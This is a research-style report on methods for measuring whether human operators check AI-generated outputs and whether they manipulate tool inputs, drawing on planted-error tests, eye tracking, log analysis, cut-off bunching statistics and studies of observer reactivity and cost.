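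PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors missed two thirds of the errors on average, and that only one doctor corrected all four drafts. If a check finds 80 per cent of such errors, a catch rate of one third means the doctors checked about 42 per cent of the faulty drafts; if it finds only half, they checked about 67 per cent. Without knowing how effective their checks were, one can't tell whether doctors missed errors mainly because they seldom checked or because they checked and saw nothing wrong.

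An edit isn't reliable evidence that someone checked the output, either. At least 65 per cent of the 20 doctors missed each error, but no more than 45 per cent sent any given faulty draft unedited. So for each error, at least four doctors edited the draft and left the mistake in.

The test was a simulation, and doctors with real patients may behave differently or not use the draft at all. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 healthcare professionals at a New York health system used 19.4 per cent of AI drafts. A doctor who writes her own reply won't send the draft's error, but she hasn't checked the draft either.

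### Obvious errors and realistic ones

Axon's Draft One, which writes police reports from body-camera audio, can insert silly sentences, such as one about a flying squirrel, into its drafts to test whether officers read them. Stanley reports that, according to Axon's chief executive, most police agencies didn't want this feature.

An officer who reads the draft will almost certainly notice the squirrel, so the share of officers who remove it is a fair estimate of the share who read the draft. That share doesn't show whether officers would notice a plausible mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* suggests planting errors of the kind AI is likely to make and tracking whether officers correct them. It describes a Carnegie Mellon University experiment in which experienced officers missed many mistakes in prewritten reports, including a false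 statement that a suspect was holding a knife. This was a research exercise, and the officers had no training in editing AI-generated text.

Planting both silly sentences and wrong street names could show how often officers read the drafts and how often they notice factual errors when they do. If officers remove 90 per cent of the silly sentences but correct only 45 per cent of the wrong names, those who read the drafts probably noticed about half of the wrong names. The two kinds of error should go in different drafts, because an officer who has just found a silly sentence may read the rest more suspiciously.

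The researcher also has to save the original drafts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found in 2025 that Draft One kept neither the first draft nor later versions. Its logs showed that an officer had requested a draft and signed a statement about reviewing it, but a police department couldn't tell from the logs whether the officer had edited the text or simply approved it.

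### Threat images at airports

Airports have long tested security screeners in a similar way during live work. Threat image projection adds a pre-recorded X-ray of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener detects it and gives her feedback. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

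Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that screeners at one European airport detected 88 per cent of projected threat images. Earlier studies had found rates of about 80 to 90 per cent. But screeners sometimes recognise the images because they look artificial. To find out how common this was, the researchers asked 51 screeners to rate a sample of 600 images. Their ratings suggested that 34 per cent of projected images were unrealistic, either because the item was oddly placed or because no terrorist would hide it there. The figure was 65 per cent for images projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8 per cent for those projected onto bags.

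Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that hit rates probably overstate how well screeners would detect real threats. They still consider the rates useful for comparing screeners, because those who detect more projected images also do better in certification tests. An employer that tests staff with unrealistic AI errors could likewise overestimate how well staff catch real ones. Planting mistakes the tool has actually made would be safer.

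Airport screeners are supposed to search every image, so when they miss an item, it usually means that they looked and didn't recognise it. An operator who misses an AI tool's error may have checked the output and overlooked the error, or may never have checked the output.

Airports also use projected images to improve detection. Real threats are so rare that screeners become less likely to notice them, and the projected images make threats appear more often. An organisation that plants many errors may have the same effect on its operators, so it will measure how they check when errors are more common than usual. If a tool is normally wrong in 2 per cent of cases and researchers plant errors in another 5 per cent, operators will see errors more than three times as often.

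### Keeping a live test safe

A planted error should never be able to harm anyone. If a doctor approves a message with a planted error, the software should stop it before it reaches the patient and show the doctor the correct draft to send instead. Someone independent should keep a list of the planted errors and be able to end the test immediately. If the organisation can't reliably stop a wrong decision from taking effect, it should use simulated or closed cases instead.

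Planting errors in police reports calls for particular caution because an officer may later swear that the report is accurate. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a memo from prosecutors in King County, Washington, about an AI-assisted report that mentioned an officer who wasn't at the scene. The prosecutors warned of devastating consequences for the case, the community and the officer. A planted error that went unnoticed could do the same damage, so these tests should use only copies that never enter the official record.

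Operators should know in advance that the organisation may plant errors, though not when. If they discover a secret test, they may stop trusting the tool and the people who run it. The warning will probably make some of them check more carefully, so the results may overstate how carefully operators normally check.

The organisation should also promise not to punish people for individual misses. An operator who catches 60 per cent of errors in the long run has about a 32 per cent chance of catching two or fewer out of five, so differences between staff tested on five planted errors each would often be due to luck.

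### Eye tracking and screen recording

An eye tracker uses a camera to estimate where on a screen someone is looking. It can show that an operator never looked at the output, or that her gaze alternated between a medicine in the draft and the same medicine in the patient's record. This pattern is better evidence of a check than how long she looked at the draft in total.

People can look at an error without noticing it. *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* explains that radiologists may overlook disease because they never look at the affected area, or because they look at it and don't recognise the abnormality. Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe showed this in 2013 by inserting a picture of a gorilla into a lung scan. Of 24 radiologists searching the scan for nodules, 83 per cent didn't report the gorilla, although most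 of those who missed it had looked directly at it.

Eye tracking is more informative in combination with planted errors:

| Did the operator look at the error? | Did she correct it? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A check found the error, or she rewrote the passage for another reason |
| Yes | No | She didn't recognise the error, or chose to leave it |
| No | Yes | She replaced the output without reading that part |
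| No | No | She didn't check that part |

If operators look at 75 of 100 planted errors and correct 60 of those 75, the researcher can estimate that they catch 80 per cent of the errors they look at. This figure may understate how well their checks work, because they may have glanced at some errors without comparing them with anything.

Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* to study how boxes drawn around suspicious areas affect a radiologist's search. Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which had a nodule or mass. The researchers set the boxes to 80 per cent sensitivity and specificity, so some abnormalities had no box and some normal images had one. This design can show where radiologists look when the boxes are wrong, but three people are too few to show how radiologists in general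 behave.

A screen recording shows what the operator opens, scrolls through and types, including in programs that the AI tool's log doesn't cover, but it doesn't show where she is looking. If a draft gives a dose of 50 mg and the doctor opens the medication record, returns to the draft and changes the dose to 5 mg, she almost certainly checked the dose. If she changes nothing, she may have checked the dose and found it correct. But she might have opened the record to find the patient's address, so the researcher should ask her soon afterwards what she was looking for.

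## How can adjusted inputs be detected?

Planted errors test whether operators notice a tool's mistakes. They don't help when the tool calculates correctly from an entry that an operator chose for its effect on the result. Researchers then have to study the entries themselves, and four different acts can produce the same entry.

Suppose a benefits office's software gives extra help to households with a monthly income below 2,000. On one client's form, the caseworker has entered 1,950.

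| What the caseworker did | How she arrived at 1,950 | What would support this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a wrong input | She typed 9,150, then noticed that she had swapped two digits | A payslip for 1,950 |
| Rounded or guessed | The client had no payslip and said he earned "a bit under two thousand" | Most incomes on her forms are multiples of 50 |
| Chose among defensible values | He earned 1,950 last month but averages 2,050, and the rules accept either figure | She uses last month's pay for all clients, even when it counts against them |
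| Entered a value to move the result | She knew that his real income of 2,050 would rule him out | An earlier entry of 2,050, and no new document to explain the change |

The last two acts can overlap. If the caseworker picks last month's pay because it qualifies the client, that is input gaming, even though her entry is accurate and within the rules.

### Fieldwork on scored tools

Researchers in the workplace can sometimes hear why an operator chose an answer. For *Child Protection Practitioners and Decision-Making Tools* (2009), Gillingham and Humphreys studied child-protection staff in Queensland, Australia. The staff used four Structured Decision Making tools, which are structured forms rather than AI, when taking in and investigating reports. The researchers found that staff didn't use the tools as the designers intended, and that the tools tended to undermine the development of expertise.

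Using a tool in an unintended way isn't always input gaming. A caseworker who makes her decision first and then answers the form's questions honestly is ignoring the tool. She is gaming it if she picks answers to match her decision.

The Midwestern caseworkers who adjusted foster children's assessments to raise payments are a clearer case. Their tool was also a scored questionnaire. They knew how to avoid suspicion, so an agency that looked only for crude statistical signs might have missed the adjustments.

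Brayne and Christin's *Technologies of Crime Prediction* reports on fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. People in both places justified predictive algorithms as more objective than human discretion. But staff who choose a tool's inputs can still exercise discretion before the calculation, and this is harder to see than an override.

### Round numbers

People who estimate a number often choose a round one. Statisticians call the resulting excess of round numbers heaping. If incomes were exact and their last digits evenly spread, about 20 per cent would end in 0 or 5. If 70 per cent do, staff or clients are probably rounding. Some real incomes are round too, so the researcher should compare a sample of entries with payslips.

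Rounding becomes suspicious when it favours one result. Suppose the researcher finds payslips for 100 clients who earn just over the 2,000 limit and 100 who earn just over 2,500, where no limit applies. Caseworkers entered less than the payslip amount for 45 clients in the first group and 22 in the second. Ordinary rounding should lower about the same number of entries in each group, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. Caseworkers may be rounding down on purpose near the limit, or they may be using a deduction that the rules allow only for clients near it.

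### Scores just past a cut-off

Input gaming can also make scores bunch on the rewarded side of a cut-off. Without gaming, the number of clients should usually change gradually from one score to the next, because clients' circumstances don't depend on where the agency set the cut-off.

The economist Justin McCrary published a formal test for this in 2008. The analyst divides the scores into narrow bins, none of which straddles the cut-off, and counts the cases in each. She fits one line through the counts below the cut-off and another through the counts above it, giving the most weight to the bins closest to the cut-off. Each line gives an estimate of how common cases are right at the cut-off. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the distribution has a jump at the cut-off.

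A simpler version needs only two bins and a calculator. Suppose clients qualify for a service with a score of 34 or more, and the neighbouring bins suggest that there should be about 400 cases with scores of 32–33 and 400 with scores of 34–35. The actual counts are 260 and 540. If each of the 800 cases were equally likely to fall on either side, the standard deviation of either count would be:

√(800 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 14.1

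The upper count is 140 higher than expected, or about 9.9 standard deviations (140 / 14.1). Chance would almost never produce such a gap. The counts are consistent with staff having moved about 140 cases over the line, but we can't tell from them which of the 540 cases were moved.

This version can give a false alarm if the distribution slopes. Suppose the two bins below the pair contain 500 and 460 cases and the two above it contain 340 and 300. The pair itself should then contain about 420 and 380. Actual counts of 440 and 360 are 2.8 standard deviations from an even split, but only 1.4 from the expected split. McCrary's fitted lines allow for the slope.

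The calculation also assumes that cases are independent. If each operator's cases are as similar to one another as in the earlier example of 15 operators with ten cases each, the 9.9 falls to about 5.9. That is still a large gap, but a result of 2.5 would fall to 1.5, which could easily be chance.

A jump can have innocent causes too. If the cut-off is 50 and staff enter the score themselves, they may just prefer round numbers, so the analyst should check whether scores also pile up at 40 and 60. Some formulas also produce certain scores more often than others. The test can miss gaming as well. If staff push some clients over the cut-off and keep as many others from crossing it, the counts won't change, and if they push clients well past it, there may be no pile-up beside it.

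### Poverty scores in Colombia

Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, looked for these signs in Colombia's national welfare system. They examined records of about 18 million people in towns and cities from 1994 to 2003. Municipalities sent interviewers to people's homes to ask about housing, utilities, schooling and income. A computer program then used a fixed formula, not AI, to turn the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families qualified for subsidised health insurance if they scored 47 or less.

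The government gave local officials the formula sometime after July 1997. From 1998, far fewer families scored just above 47 than just below it, and the gap grew over the following years. Before then, Camacho and Conover found no clear jump at 47, but they found bursts of interviews around mayoral elections. At first, many people believed an interview was enough to qualify, so a politician could win support by arranging more of them. In the version published in 2011, Camacho and Conover call the timing of the interviews strategic and the later changes to scores corrupt. Those changes weren't workarounds, because winning votes was not the system's goal.

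When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the stored answers, most matched the recorded scores. Officials had therefore seldom overwritten the final score, so most of the manipulation must have affected the answers.

Some municipalities left more obvious signs of adjustment. Most of the formula's weights have four decimal places, so it almost never produces a whole number. Yet four municipalities had whole-number scores that the formula could not have generated, all below the cut-off. Another municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. They all had a score of 31, the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry worker.

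Across the country, Camacho and Conover flagged about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of others in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97 per cent scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in a national household survey from 1993.

Other discrepancies were harder to interpret. The data-entry worker had to type in the year's minimum wage, which the program used to calculate each family's relative income. In 720 municipalities, some income results didn't match the recalculated ones. Camacho and Conover suggest that municipalities may have entered the wrong wage "by accident or on purpose". A single mistyped wage could have changed many scores.

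They also tested several innocent explanations for the jump. The questionnaire allows roughly 16 billion combinations of answers, but the resulting scores don't cluster at 47. A recession in 1999 could have made more families poor, but household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003 show no jump when scored with the same formula. Municipalities also didn't shift their interviews towards poorer neighbourhoods, and doing so would have moved the whole distribution rather than produced a sharp drop at one score.

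The jump was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only in the six months before the next election. This suggests a political motive, but it doesn't show who changed any particular answer. Interviewers or families could also have changed answers, and Camacho and Conover mention stories of people hiding possessions or borrowing children for the interview. They estimate that roughly three million people had their scores changed. Some of those people may have been in real need that the formula missed.

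### Edits made after a result appears

Camacho and Conover had only the stored answers. An agency whose log keeps every version of an entry can also see what operators changed after the score appeared. It should compare these edits with those they made before seeing the score. Suppose 52 per cent of the 500 edits caseworkers made before seeing the score raised it, compared with 80 per cent of the 300 they made afterwards. If they noticed and fixed the same kinds of mistake at both stages, the percentages should be similar.

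But seeing the result may change which mistakes staff notice. A caseworker who expected a high score and gets a low one has good reason to look for a typing error, and may find a real one. Suppose 100 forms contain mistakes, half of which make the score too low and half too high. If she rechecks only the low scores, she will correct the 50 mistakes that lowered scores and leave the 50 that raised them, so her edits will push scores up overall even though each one is honest.

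A check against the case files would show that her edits are accurate. To find the bias, the agency would also have to check high scores she left alone. It could reduce the problem by asking for the same recheck of cases on both sides of the cut-off.

The time between the two entries can also help. If a caseworker changes an answer six seconds after seeing the score, she probably didn't phone the school first, though she may have spotted a typing error in that time.

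### Repeated runs until the answer changes

Bank staff can sometimes run an application several times before submitting it. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020) examines almost a quarter of a million retail loan applications handled by officers whose pay depended on how many loans they made. The bank's model calculated ratings only from "hard" information (facts, such as income, that officers can enter as data) and not from the officers' opinions. The paper found that officers still manipulated the ratings significantly.

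In an earlier version of the paper, Berg and colleagues report that officers increasingly used multiple trials to move loans over the cut-off. They found this by comparing loans on either side of the cut-off and by looking at what happened when the bank changed it. The second comparison helps rule out typing errors as the explanation, because they would not be expected to shift with the cut-off.

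Loans with more trials were also more likely to default. This supports the explanation that officers manipulated the inputs, because the ratings should have become more accurate if officers had used the extra trials only to correct mistakes. But borderline applicants may both need more trials and be riskier, so the most useful comparison is between loans with the same final rating.

A loan officer may also rerun an application because she doesn't understand the result. In their analysis of interviews, Lee and colleagues classed trial-and-error attempts to change an outcome as a sign that the system was opaque and workers needed explanations. An officer might try a lower loan amount to find out what to recommend to a customer, without intending to submit false data. In a separate design exercise, the study's finance workers sketched explanations showing customers which changes would lead to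 a different decision. A bank could offer a practice mode for such questions, so that the log separates exploratory runs from real applications. The bank could then check whether any invented values ended up in a real application.

An operator using a language model may not need to change the input to get a different answer. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a model recommends approving an application in 20 per cent of runs. If the runs are independent, an operator who tries five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one approval (1 − 0.8⁵). If she saves only that answer, the file looks the same as if the model had recommended approval the first time.

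Operators may also ask twice as an informal check on whether the model is consistent. Researchers can distinguish this from seeking an approval by looking at when operators stop. Someone checking for consistency might always ask three times, while someone seeking an approval will tend to stop once she gets it. If operators ask again after 40 per cent of refusals but only 5 per cent of approvals, the answer is influencing whether they continue. They may still have a good reason, such as a rule that requires a second look before refusing anyone.

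Changes to the wording of a prompt are another clue. An operator who adds a customer's missing income may be making a correction, while one who adds "explain why this application should be approved" is asking for a particular conclusion. To tell the difference, the researcher needs every prompt and answer, including those the operator discarded.

### Differences between staff with similar cases

A caseworker may be adjusting inputs if her clients land just over the cut-off far more often than her colleagues' do. The comparison is fair only if they get similar cases, for example because the office assigns calls by rota. Suppose each caseworker handles 100 cases, and the usual rate of changing an answer after seeing the score is 10 per cent. By chance alone, most caseworkers would have between 4 and 16 such cases. One with 25 would be five standard deviations above the average.

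A caseworker with 17 would be less remarkable. Each caseworker has only a small chance of being more than two standard deviations above average, but among 12 people there is about a one in four chance that somebody will be. An agency that investigates whoever ranks highest each month will investigate many people who were merely unlucky.

Staff with similar records can also have different clients. The most experienced caseworker may get the families whose circumstances change during the call, so she would make honest edits more often. Some differences also come from the tool. A loan officer told Lee and colleagues about two friends in very similar situations. The system approved one and denied the other, and the officer couldn't explain why. If two such cases were in different officers' files, one officer could look lenient and the other strict.

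If a supervisor teaches the whole team to choose the same answers, no caseworker will stand out. The researcher would have to compare the team with other teams or, as in Colombia, look for answers that are too similar across clients.

### How drivers adapted to attention reminders

People often learn gradually how a system responds to them, and recordings over several weeks can show this. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), a study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, followed 14 drivers for a month. None had used partial automation before. They drove 2020 Teslas with Autopilot, which controls speed and steering but requires the driver to pay attention. If the car detects too little driver input, it displays a reminder, then adds sounds, and eventually slows down and disables Autopilot for the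 rest of the trip.

The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on. Between the first and fourth weeks, the estimated rate of reminders that ended at the first stage rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of reminders that escalated fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers also spent more time looking away from the road and doing things unrelated to driving, so the drop in escalated reminders alone could wrongly suggest that they had become more attentive. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned the sequence of reminders and found periods in which they could do other things.

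The sample is small, and the fall in escalated reminders could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 83 per cent. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 times the car made Autopilot unavailable. The recordings also don't show what drivers intended. A driver may have worked out how long she could look away, or she may have become more relaxed in a car that seemed to drive well. Either would lead to more first reminders, and practice at recognising them would lead to fewer escalated ones. The abstract of the 2025 journal version presents the same interpretation.

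Not everyone goes through a visible learning period. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* describes another four-week trial, with Volvo's Pilot Assist. Two groups became more distracted while using the system as the trial went on, but the third was highly distracted from the start. Comparing early and late behaviour would miss the problem in the third group.

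A fall in suspicious edits made after the score appears is weak evidence that operators have stopped gaming the inputs. A new caseworker might at first change several answers after seeing the score, then learn which ones matter and enter the adjusted answers from the start. Her later edits would disappear, although her scores would still bunch past the cut-off. If a colleague had coached her on her first day, she might never have made any such edits.

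### What interviews must add

A statistical pattern can show that scores depend on the cut-off in a way that clients' circumstances don't explain. To learn whether an operator meant to change the result, a researcher needs to find out what the operator knew and wanted at the time. This includes whether she knew where the cut-off was, whether she had received a new document between the two entries, and whether a supervisor told her which answer to use.

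The researcher should also interview operators about some cases that show no suspicious sign, so that an invitation to an interview isn't an accusation. Before asking for an explanation of a case, she should look at the documents the operator had. If an operator says she corrected the income from a payslip, the researcher can check the payslip. If it shows the figure from before the correction, the operator may have misread it or known it was out of date, so the researcher still has to ask.

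Interviews can also explain a pattern that nobody has recorded. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios interviewed sixty drivers in Australia about how they had adapted to driver assistance systems. A driver can explain that she looks away because she trusts the car, or because she has learned when the next reminder will come.

The reason for adjusting inputs matters when an organisation decides what to change. Two bankers told Lee and colleagues about customers whose bankruptcies followed medical-insurance problems or natural disasters. The system gave them little opportunity to record this context. They didn't say that they altered other entries to compensate, but an officer who wanted to account for such circumstances might. Her loans would then bunch past the cut-off just like those of an officer who wanted a bonus. The bank could help the officer who lacked a place to record context by adding a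 field for exceptional circumstances and a person to review them, but it would have to change how it pays its staff to address the bonus motive.

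## What does each method cost, and does watching change the work?

The best evidence on what each method finds for its cost comes from research on medication errors. In 2002, Elizabeth Flynn and colleagues published a comparison of three methods at 36 hospitals and nursing facilities in Colorado and Georgia. Nurses and pharmacy technicians checked the same 2,556 doses in three ways: watching staff give medicines, reviewing patients' charts and reading incident reports. They counted an error whenever a dose differed from the prescriber's order, and a pharmacist independently confirmed 457 errors.

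The observers found 300 of these errors and missed a third of the total, while the chart reviewers found 17 and the people reading incident reports found one. Observation cost $4.82 a dose, almost eight times as much as chart review at $0.63. But because the observers found so many more errors, observation cost only about $41 for each error found, compared with about $95 for chart review.

Incident reports did so badly partly because people can report an error only if they know it occurred, as the review *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients* points out. The National Academies' *Preventing Medication Errors* (2007) also cites time pressure, fear of punishment and the lack of any obvious benefit from reporting. It notes that hospitals that stopped punishing people received more reports, but these still vastly understated the number of errors.

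The National Academies also describe a 1998 comparison by Jha and colleagues, who looked for injuries caused by medicines rather than for errors. Of 617 injuries, chart review found 65 per cent, a computer program that searched hospital records found 45 per cent, and voluntary reports found 4 per cent. Chart review and the program had only 12 per cent in common, so a hospital that used either method alone would have missed many injuries that the other found.

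The overlap also gives a rough estimate of the total number of injuries, including those both methods missed. Chart reviewers found about 400 and the program about 280, with about 75 in common, so the program found roughly 19 per cent of the chart reviewers' cases. If it also found 19 per cent of all injuries, there were about 1,500. This is probably too high, because the two methods seem to have been good at finding different kinds of injury, which reduces the overlap. An organisation could make the same calculation for input changes found by observers and by log analysis, but the result could be too high for the same reason.

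Voluntary reporting should work poorly for AI tools too. An operator who ignores a risk score has little reason to fill in a form about it, and one who has accepted a wrong output doesn't know there is anything to report. The ratio of 300 errors to 17 is less likely to hold. Flynn's observers could compare each dose with a written order, but there is seldom a written standard for how an operator should check an AI tool. It is also easier to see someone give a patient a tablet than to see someone read a score. Finally, an AI tool's log may automatically record events that a nurse would have to write in a chart.

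Medication errors were also common. *Personalised, predictive and preventive medication process in hospitals* describes a related study of 36 institutions in the same two states, in which observers found errors in 19 per cent of doses. Rarer behaviour costs much more to find. At Flynn's cost per dose and detection rate, observers would spend about $1,470 to find each instance of a behaviour that occurred in one case in 200.

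The definition of an error matters as much as the method. In the related study, 43 per cent of the errors were doses given at the wrong time, which other researchers might not count. *How to get over with medication errors underestimation* reports at least one error in 98.8 per cent of the doses given on three transplant wards, and warns that studies differ in whether they count lapses such as poor sterile technique. Likewise, an audit that counts every unopened explanation as a failure to check will produce a much higher figure than one that counts only unopened scores.

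### Staff time and money

Log analysis takes little of the operators' time. When researchers in Utrecht tested SWORD, the framework for finding unusual cases in logs, they interviewed one doctor from each department for an hour and a half. Earlier studies of workarounds using interviews and observation took 20 to 30 hours of experts' time per case study. But the Utrecht researchers spent most of their time extracting and preparing data from software that stored it in hundreds of tables. Part of the saving also comes from earlier fieldwork, on which SWORD partly relies.

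Published field studies seldom include a budget, but the hours spent give a rough estimate of the cost. Lebovitz and colleagues watched radiologists for 500 hours, or about half an hour per case. If each hour of watching required another hour for writing up and coding, the study took at least 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks. Assuming $60 an hour for salary and overheads, that is $60,000. On the same assumptions, and if each of the 24 interviews took three hours including notes, Galsgaard and Buch's study of two Danish hospitals would have taken about 170 hours and cost about $10,000.

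The only price available for an airline's LOSA is a claim by a company that sells software. *Reduce LOSA Costs* (2014), a post on a blog about aviation safety software, says an audit easily costs more than $50,000. The price depends on the number of observers and flights, the work of cleaning the data, and whether the airline hires outsiders. According to the FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), a full audit takes 6 to 12 months from planning to report, and an airline should repeat it every three years.

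In their guide to maintenance and ramp audits, Ma and Rankin envisage a planning team of eight to ten people, 16 hours of training for each observer, and observations over one to three months. They recommend repeating the audit every six months to a year. Not every organisation finishes its first audit. *Line Operations Safety Assessments (LOSA) in Maintenance and Ramp Environments* (Crayton, Hackworth and colleagues, 2017) reports a small survey in which all the respondents from ramp programmes had completed every phase, but those from maintenance programmes had reached various stages.

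An audit of 150 decisions with an AI tool should take less staff time than an airline's audit. If five operators trained as observers for 16 hours each, and each decision took half an hour to watch and write up, training would take 80 hours and observation 75. Planning, a review meeting and analysis might bring the total to 300 hours. For about half of those hours, operators would be away from their own cases, and the project's budget may not include that time.

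The table compares the methods. Entries marked "est." are rough estimates for a medium-sized study of an AI tool, and nobody has tested them.

| Method | Set-up time | Researcher's or observer's time per case | Operator's time | Skills needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview about one decision | 1–2 weeks (est.) | 3 hours, including notes and coding (est.) | 1 hour (est.) | Neutral questioning; some knowledge of the work |
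| Diary | 2–4 weeks, with a trial on real shifts (est.) | 5 minutes (est.) | 1–2 minutes an entry, plus a briefing (est.) | Form design; chasing missing entries |
| Shadowing | 1–3 months for access and ethics approval (est.) | Half an hour of watching at the US hospital; an hour with notes and coding (est.) | A few minutes of questions per case (est.) | Note-taking; familiarity with the operators' vocabulary |
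| Observation audit | 2–4 months (est.) | Half an hour (est.) | 16 hours' training for each operator who observes, as in maintenance; a few minutes for the person observed (est.) | Trained peers; an analyst; someone to negotiate with the union |
| Log analysis | 1–3 months of data preparation (est.) | Seconds, once the rules work (est.) | 1.5 hours for each expert in Utrecht | Databases; statistics; an expert who knows the work |
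| Planted errors | 2–3 months (est.) | 10 minutes to write and track each error (est.) | The time the operator spends checking, plus an explanation afterwards (est.) | Software changes; an independent person to prevent harm |

Log analysis takes less effort per case as the number of cases grows, because most of the work comes at the start. With shadowing, the effort per case hardly falls, since the thousandth case takes almost as long to watch as the tenth.

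Organisations may recover the money if they act on what they learn. Ma and Rankin describe an audit at an unnamed airline, which showed that technicians needed three hours to disable the movable panels on the front of a Boeing 767's wing before working on them. The airline replaced 37 pages of instructions with a two-page card, and the job now takes 30 to 45 minutes. A similar saving would offset 300 hours of audit time after about 130 jobs.

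Forecasts of such savings deserve more suspicion. In Ma and Rankin's invented example, an airline loses $3.6 million a year to delays caused by slow paperwork. It spends $2 million on portable computers and printers, eliminates 60 per cent of the delays and earns a return of 8 per cent in the first year. Including the cost of an audit, using the software company's $50,000, lowers the return to about 5 per cent.

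### How people behave in front of an observer

Reactivity is the change in people's behaviour when they know someone is watching. In a study published in 2014, Jocelyn Srigley and colleagues measured it in two units of a Canadian teaching hospital. For eight months, an electronic system recorded every use of the soap and hand-rub dispensers. It also tracked the auditors who walked around checking whether staff cleaned their hands.

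Staff used each dispenser within an auditor's sight 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 times an hour for dispensers out of sight during the same period. In the few minutes before an auditor arrived, the rate at the same dispensers was 1.50, so the increase wasn't simply due to auditors choosing busy places. Auditors in the corridor were clearly seeing more hand cleaning than usual, though the rate inside patients' rooms didn't change significantly. The system counted how often staff cleaned their hands, not how often they should have, so these figures aren't compliance rates.

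The FAA accepts that people stick to the rules in front of an auditor. But it maintains, without offering data, that employees "soon ease back into their normal behavior" when peers observe them. Ma and Rankin similarly write that people tend to forget about an observer over prolonged periods. Yet they also list greater alertness to safe working among the people observed as a benefit of an audit, and they expect peer pressure to change behaviour. If it does, later observations will show behaviour that the audit has already influenced.

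A study in Tanzania provides a better test, though it concerned clinicians rather than aircraft technicians. Kenneth Leonard and Melkiory Masatu (2006) asked patients what had happened in their consultations, including patients seen before the research team arrived. By the patients' accounts, the quality of care rose by 13 percentage points when the team arrived, then gradually fell to about its earlier level by somewhere between the 10th and 15th consultation.

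The clinicians gradually returned to their usual way of working, but only after an observer had watched them many times. In a LOSA, an observer may join a crew for only one flight. Even if everyone in the company gets used to the programme, the two pilots on that flight still have a stranger watching them for the first time.

This complicates the choice of sample size. Observing 150 operators once each gives a more precise estimate than observing 15 operators ten times, but it means observing everyone when they are most self-conscious. If an observer's presence raised the rate of checking by 13 points in the first case, and the effect faded steadily to nothing over 12 cases, the one-case design would overstate checking by 13 points and the ten-case design by about 8. An observer who could stay longer might discard the first dozen cases, but that would add several hours per operator.

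Some behaviour changes less when people are watched. In a British study published in 2001, Bryony Dean and Nick Barber found no evidence that observing nurses affected how often they made medication errors, probably because nurses don't know they are making most of these errors and so can't choose to stop. Opening a risk score is more like cleaning one's hands, because it takes a second and the operator can guess what the observer hopes to see. Input gaming is even easier to stop for a morning of observation.

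Researchers can reduce the effect by not telling people exactly what they are counting. *Evaluation of drug administration errors in a teaching hospital* describes a study in a Paris hospital that used "disguised observation". Nurses knew a pharmacist was watching them and had heard that the aim was to improve how the hospital gave medicines. Each was free to refuse and gave written consent. A researcher could similarly tell caseworkers that she is studying how they handle reports, without mentioning the risk score. She would need an ethics committee's approval and should explain the full purpose afterwards, since caseworkers who discover it for themselves may not trust the next researcher.

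An organisation can also use the tool's log to measure reactivity, much as the Canadian researchers did with the dispensers. If operators open the score in 82 per cent of cases when an observer is beside them and in 62 per cent of similar cases on other days, the observer's presence probably accounts for much of the difference. The comparison works only for actions the log records.

### Does known logging change behaviour too?

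Researchers who analyse old logs can't have influenced the work, because it was already finished. The Utrecht researchers count this as an advantage over interviews and observation. But the people who did the work may have known that the software was recording it and behaved differently as a result.

The evidence suggests that operators will change how they work if they think somebody looks at the records. Bradley Staats, Hengchen Dai and colleagues (2017) studied 42 hospitals that used electronic badges to monitor whether each member of staff cleaned their hands. Compliance rose considerably after monitoring began, then gradually declined. When hospitals stopped monitoring individuals, compliance fell below its level before monitoring began. These hospitals wanted to change behaviour, so a routine log that nobody has mentioned for five years probably has less effect.

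Many of the students whose internet traffic Hu and colleagues recorded also said they had changed what they did online. But they had joined a research project, so they had more reason to think about the recording than an employee using ordinary office software.

The risk may therefore be greatest when the monitoring is announced. If an agency plans to tell caseworkers in March that it will analyse how they use the risk score, it should first save the data from January and February, provided it has a lawful reason to use them. A jump in opened scores in March would show how much the announcement mattered, but not whether the caseworkers had started to take the scores into account.

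### What staff need to be promised

People who expect punishment will hide what they do or refuse to take part. Ma and Rankin warn that technicians who suspect managers of using a LOSA to spy on them may respond with an "angel" performance. They say that before starting, an organisation must have committed support from senior management, including money, and acceptance from both the workforce and the union or other employee groups. They also advise against starting just after a serious accident, when everyone is unusually careful.

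Voluntary participation can bias the results. For the study of medication errors in 36 institutions, the researchers approached 62. Of these, 26 (about 42 per cent) declined, and the researchers replaced them at random. The institutions that declined may well have had more to hide or less time to spare. An organisation should publish how many operators refused, without their names. If refusals cluster in one team, the audit's results are weak evidence about that team.

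An operator also needs to be able to refuse without embarrassment. Ma and Rankin tell observers to explain the study and then walk away so that the technicians can discuss it. An email that copies in the team's manager would make refusing awkward.

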